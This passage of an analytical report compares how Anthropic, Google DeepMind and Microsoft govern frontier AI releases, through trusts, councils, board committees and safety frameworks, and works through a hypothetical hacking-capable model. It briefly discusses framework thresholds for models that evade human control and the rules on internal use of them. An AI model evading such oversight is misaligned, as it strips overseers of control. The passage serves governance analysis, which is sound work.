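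The trustees' expertise has also shifted away from AI safety. The five original members included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND. Of those five, only Shah remains. The current members have expertise in global health, national security, economics and physics, but none has made a career of AI safety research, although Anthropic's filing still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke may well be better than an alignment researcher at standing up to a chief executive, and Stubbs has long experience of weighing scientific evidence, but neither would easily spot a flaw in a safety evaluation without expert help.

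Vacancies have been a recurring problem for the Trust, which was designed to have five members. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and nobody new joined until Fontaine in June 2025, so the Trust had three members for over a year.

### What has the Trust done?

Most of the Trust's known actions are appointments of directors and new trustees. It also wrote a closing commentary of about two pages for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). It does not appear to have removed a director or publicly refused to approve a Risk Report.

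The best evidence that the Trust has influenced a release is a Financial Times report that trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. If the report is right, managers consult the trustees on important launches and the trustees favor caution. But encouragement is only advice, and Anthropic's managers may have wanted a limited release anyway. The episode does not show what would happen if the trustees wanted a delay and Amodei did not.

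### The hypothetical case at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic had built the model that can break into well-protected systems. Before a release, its Frontier Red Team would analyze how the model could help attackers, and the company could delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The safety and risk committee could press them to wait. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to leave such a decision to the board.

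Whether the managers needed the Trust's approval would depend on how they justified the release. If they argued that the safeguards would hold, they could probably go ahead over the safety team's doubts without asking the Trust. If they conceded that the safeguards were weak but argued that rivals had already released similar models, the Trust would have to approve. This argument would be tempting, since OpenAI released Astra after finding that it had reached the "critical" cyber level. The approval decision would be the Trust's best chance to stop the launch, if the trustees understood the evidence and held firm.

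If Amodei went ahead without a required approval, the Trust could remove its directors and elect others willing to dismiss him. That would take time, and filling one of the seats also requires someone else's approval. Meanwhile, the founders and employees could try to overrule the Trust. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back, while Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote. But they might side with the Trust, because many reportedly doubt that the company can safely release its strongest models.

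Delaying a launch could also cost Anthropic funding, on top of the lost sales. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for the company to revenue targets.

The Trust's power over internal use is less clear. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers development as well as deployment, so managers might need the Trust's approval to continue work on the model if they relied on the argument about rivals. Otherwise, engineers could keep using the model to build its successor, and the trustees could only advise against it or press the board. Mowshowitz describes using AI to build better AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and the company has told investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Trustees who asked managers to stop using the model internally would therefore be asking for a much bigger sacrifice than a delayed release.

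## Who oversees AI safety at Google DeepMind and Microsoft?

At both companies, managers decide which models to release. The boards of directors oversee AI in general terms, and there is no public record of either board approving or blocking a particular model. Both AI businesses are part of very large listed companies, so their directors must also oversee advertising, cloud computing and antitrust cases.

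### Alphabet's board and founders

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. The Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board oversees AI risk, along with financial reporting, privacy, security and legal compliance. An audit committee is a sensible choice for checking whether managers follow their own procedures, but a less obvious one for judging whether a model's safeguards against hackers will hold.

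In practice, Alphabet's directors answer to two shareholders, Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. They hold most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and as of 2025 this gave them slightly more than half of all votes. Together they can elect or remove the board even if every other shareholder disagrees. They could use this power to stop a dangerous model, though nothing requires them to get involved, and outside shareholders couldn't replace directors who allowed a release the founders wanted. Both founders are also directors, and Brin has worked on Gemini, Google's main family of models, so he is not a detached overseer.

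### The forum and the three councils

Four bodies below the board review Google's most advanced AI work. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes two of them, the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. As of March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed the leaders of the other two bodies.

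| Body | Leaders or members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not public | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Analyzes extreme risks from AGI and recommends safety measures |
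| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Makes recommendations to the board and management on the long-term effects of AGI |

Only the Launch Review forum has a stated power to approve a release, and Google has published the least about it. Legg's council only makes "recommendations on safety measures", according to a post he co-wrote, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025).

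The AGI Futures Council comes closest to a board-level body, because some of its members are Alphabet directors. But Google hasn't identified them, and Alphabet's board includes its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its founders. The council could therefore consist only of Pichai and other senior managers, which would add no independence. Its topics range from technical safety to "scientific moonshots" and international standards.

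DeepMind's leadership has changed since Google published these descriptions. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since he co-founded it, gave up daily management to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead DeepMind and report to Pichai. Unless the councils now report to someone else, their leaders work for Kavukcuoglu, whose main job is to get Gemini models built and shipped.

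That job was going badly at the time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, that OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead, and that several leading researchers had left for rivals. Pichai told staff that Google had to accelerate. A reviewer who wanted to delay the next model would have had to say so while the company was under pressure to move faster.

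### What Google's framework requires

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't name any of the four bodies. Google published this version, 3.1, on April 17, and it was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Once a model has crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds, Google can generally release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The three-sentence section on governance doesn't identify that function.

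Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced an earlier, more specific version that required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before general release. That version gave the two DeepMind councils as examples of such bodies. The Launch Review forum is now the most likely body to approve the safety case, since it approves releases, but Google could assign the task to another group without breaking its published rules. The vaguer wording also weakens California's SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework, because the state can hardly penalize Google for bypassing a council that the framework doesn't mention.

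Google's framework is, however, explicit about internal use. It defines "high-risk internal deployments" as uses by employees that could lead to severe harm, and gives the automation of AI research as an example. If a model has crossed a threshold for AI research or for evading human control, the governance function must accept the risk before such use begins. It is unclear whether the safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have any say before a model is used internally in this way.

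This rule has two gaps. It doesn't apply to models that have crossed only a misuse threshold, such as the one for cyberattacks, so employees can keep using those without the same approval. It also exempts "further development", even though Google's internal use of one model may be a large part of how it develops the next. Much also depends on Google's assessment of which thresholds a model has crossed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

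### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

In late August 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people who assess AI's risks and social effects out of DeepMind and into Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Google scheduled the move for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

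Some of the staff feared losing their independence and their access to the people developing Gemini, which would make it harder to know what to look for. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes the newspaper's account, adds that some asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind and that Google refused. Google replied that many teams across the company work on AI safety, and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform the safety of models and products.

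Google's reply has some merit, because a safety team outside DeepMind no longer answers to the head of Gemini development and so is, on paper, more independent. But a lobbying division has its own reasons to prefer reassuring findings, and distance from the engineers is a disadvantage. Google made the latter point itself in April 2024, when its *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible AI teams were moving into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google has not explained why closeness matters less now. It is also unclear whether King, whose title was vice president for responsibility, still co-chairs her council.

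### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders had tried to avoid this degree of integration. Google bought the company in 2014 and covered its large losses, and for years afterwards the founders negotiated for a separate legal structure of a kind that nonprofit groups use. They argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021. The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* attributes the story to The Wall Street Journal.

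The plan might have produced something like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust, though it could have failed in the same ways. DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers, much as OpenAI needed Microsoft's in 2023. But executives at an independent DeepMind could have appealed to its own directors. Now, a DeepMind executive who loses an argument with Pichai can appeal only to Alphabet's board, on which Pichai sits.

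### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The clearest public test of Google's internal review came in March 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told Fortune (2025) that companies promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and again under a G7 code of conduct. Google had also signed commitments on public transparency at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

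Google called the charge that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The company had labeled the model a "preview", so it could argue that the full release was still to come. That defense is weak because anyone could use the model and its risks didn't depend on the label. In August 2025, a group of British lawmakers wrote a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Fortune, 2025).

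None of Google's councils made sure the public had the safety evidence on launch day, even though the company had promised transparency. Nobody has shown that the model was dangerous or that Google skipped its tests.

Google's reporting has improved a great deal since then. It published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) when that model launched in November, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, and commissioned tests from outside evaluators. The report on Gemini 4 Argon runs to more than 90 pages, with separate sections on external testing and loss of control. SB 53 now makes part of this reporting compulsory by requiring large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model.

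Argon is also the best evidence that Google will hold a model back. On September 30, 2026, the company said it would keep Argon from the general public for now and give access only to a restricted group (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). On October 13, it published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's managers had strong reasons to release Argon widely after several months of delays, so the decision to restrict it counts in favor of the company's oversight system. But outsiders don't know whether the Launch Review forum insisted on the restriction, a council recommended it, or Kavukcuoglu and Pichai chose it themselves.

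### Microsoft's board committee and offices

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so in principle its investors could vote out directors who neglected AI safety, but they seem more likely to complain about slow growth. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also chairs the board that is supposed to supervise him.

Microsoft's board delegates responsible AI to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. According to the charter quoted in Microsoft's *Reporting governance and approach*, the committee assists the board in overseeing policies and risks related to environmental sustainability, privacy, digital safety, responsible AI, competition, trade and national security. Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, chaired it as of 2024. Its members are outside directors, who are more independent of management than anyone on DeepMind's councils. But the committee's role is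 to assist the board, and nothing in the charter suggests that it votes on individual models. Because it covers so many subjects, it probably has a few hours a year for AI.

Management does most of the daily work. Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write company-wide rules and review sensitive uses of AI. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, has led it. Aether, a committee of researchers and engineers dating from 2017, advises senior leaders on difficult questions about AI but has no power to make decisions. The leaders of Microsoft's corporate responsibility work report to Brad Smith, the company's president, who reports to Nadella.

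### Who can release a Microsoft model?

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, is clearer than Google's about who decides. The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving the test results and a written recommendation. The recommendation must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The decision-makers must also judge whether the staff who wrote it made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full capabilities.

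Because the framework includes the words "or their delegates", the named class of senior people need not be accountable for every dangerous model. They can pass the decision to someone closer to the product team, and the framework sets no limit on who that may be. Whoever holds Crampton's role reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them, and the company must publish any material change within 30 days. The board does not have to approve such changes.

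Under the framework, Microsoft tests its most advanced models during training and before release, and repeats the first stage of testing at least every six months. Experts outside the development team decide when to bring in external evaluators. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously. The framework has no thresholds yet for loss of control or harmful manipulation because Microsoft is still working out how to test for them.

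### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's framework mainly covers models that it builds or heavily retrains, but much of its AI business has run on OpenAI's models. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major OpenAI models before either company released them. On paper, this was stronger than any other safety oversight at Microsoft, because half of the reviewers had loyalties outside the company.

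The joint board's oversight failed early on. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that it had, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand. OpenAI's own directors reportedly learned of the test by chance from an employee.

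The trial was small, and no serious harm came to light. But an approval rule works only if the people running a product treat it as binding. The India team either didn't know about the rule or didn't think it applied to a limited test, and no public penalty followed.

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. Neither company appears to have announced its end, but Microsoft's 2026 framework doesn't mention it, and OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 loosened the partnership the board served. Even if the board still exists, it has no obvious authority over models Microsoft develops on its own.

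### Should managers review their own models?

There is a good case for having managers and staff scientists oversee safety. They understand the models better than part-time directors do, can meet the same afternoon if a test goes wrong, and get involved much earlier. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council can question a research project long before there is anything to launch, and Microsoft's reviewers see results while a model is still in training. The outside overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on what managers tell them.

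Google and Microsoft are also large companies that earn most of their money from other businesses, so a delayed model threatens them less than it would threaten OpenAI or Anthropic. A manager at Google can recommend a delay without worrying that it will put the company's survival at risk.

The objection is that the reviewers answer to the people who want the release. Pichai or Nadella can promote, move or overrule them without making it public. Google, for example, transferred its responsibility team, which assesses risk, over the team's objections, and the team had nobody independent to appeal to. Microsoft promises to protect employees from retaliation for raising concerns, but that doesn't help much if the company hears the concerns and launches anyway.

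Management review therefore seems good at finding problems but poor at settling serious disagreements about them. A company can combine it with board oversight, as OpenAI does with a staff group for the technical work and directors who can overrule it. Google and Microsoft also have staff groups for the technical work, but they rely on general-purpose boards with many other duties to oversee them.

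### The hypothetical case at Google and Microsoft

At Google, the model that can break into well-protected systems would probably cross the framework's cyber threshold. Staff would write a safety case, and the "appropriate governance function", most likely the Launch Review forum, would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Reviewers would weigh the safety team's doubts, but the framework also allows them to consider whether another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Google's managers can accept that as a reason to release the model without approval from a body like the Trust at Anthropic.

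A limited release would be the easiest compromise, and Argon suggests that Google would choose it. If Kavukcuoglu pressed for a full launch and Pichai backed him, Legg's council could object but not stop them. Alphabet's audit committee might hear about the dispute afterwards. Page and Brin could step in at any time if they were told about the dispute and agreed with the safety team.

Meanwhile, Google's engineers could use the model for ordinary coding, because the cyber threshold doesn't restrict internal use. Using it to automate AI research might require approval, but only if the model had also crossed a threshold for research ability or for evading oversight. A model that hacks hardened systems without help may well have crossed the oversight threshold, so the rule on internal use could matter more than the rule on release.

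At Microsoft, the same model would score "high" or "critical" for offensive cyber operations. Under its own rules, the company could not release the model until it scored medium or below in new tests. If the safety team still doubted the safeguards, it would have to say so in any honest recommendation. The executive officers would then have to delay the launch or claim a confidence that their experts lacked. SB 53 makes such a claim legally risky, though its fines would be too small to deter Microsoft.

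If the officers concluded that they couldn't reduce the risk, they would have to pause both development and deployment. As written, this requirement goes further than Google's rule, but the officers themselves would decide whether the risk could be reduced, and work could continue while they looked for better safeguards. The framework doesn't specify whether "deployment" includes use by Microsoft's own engineers. Pritzker's committee could ask Smith about these issues at its next meeting, but the model might already be on sale by then.
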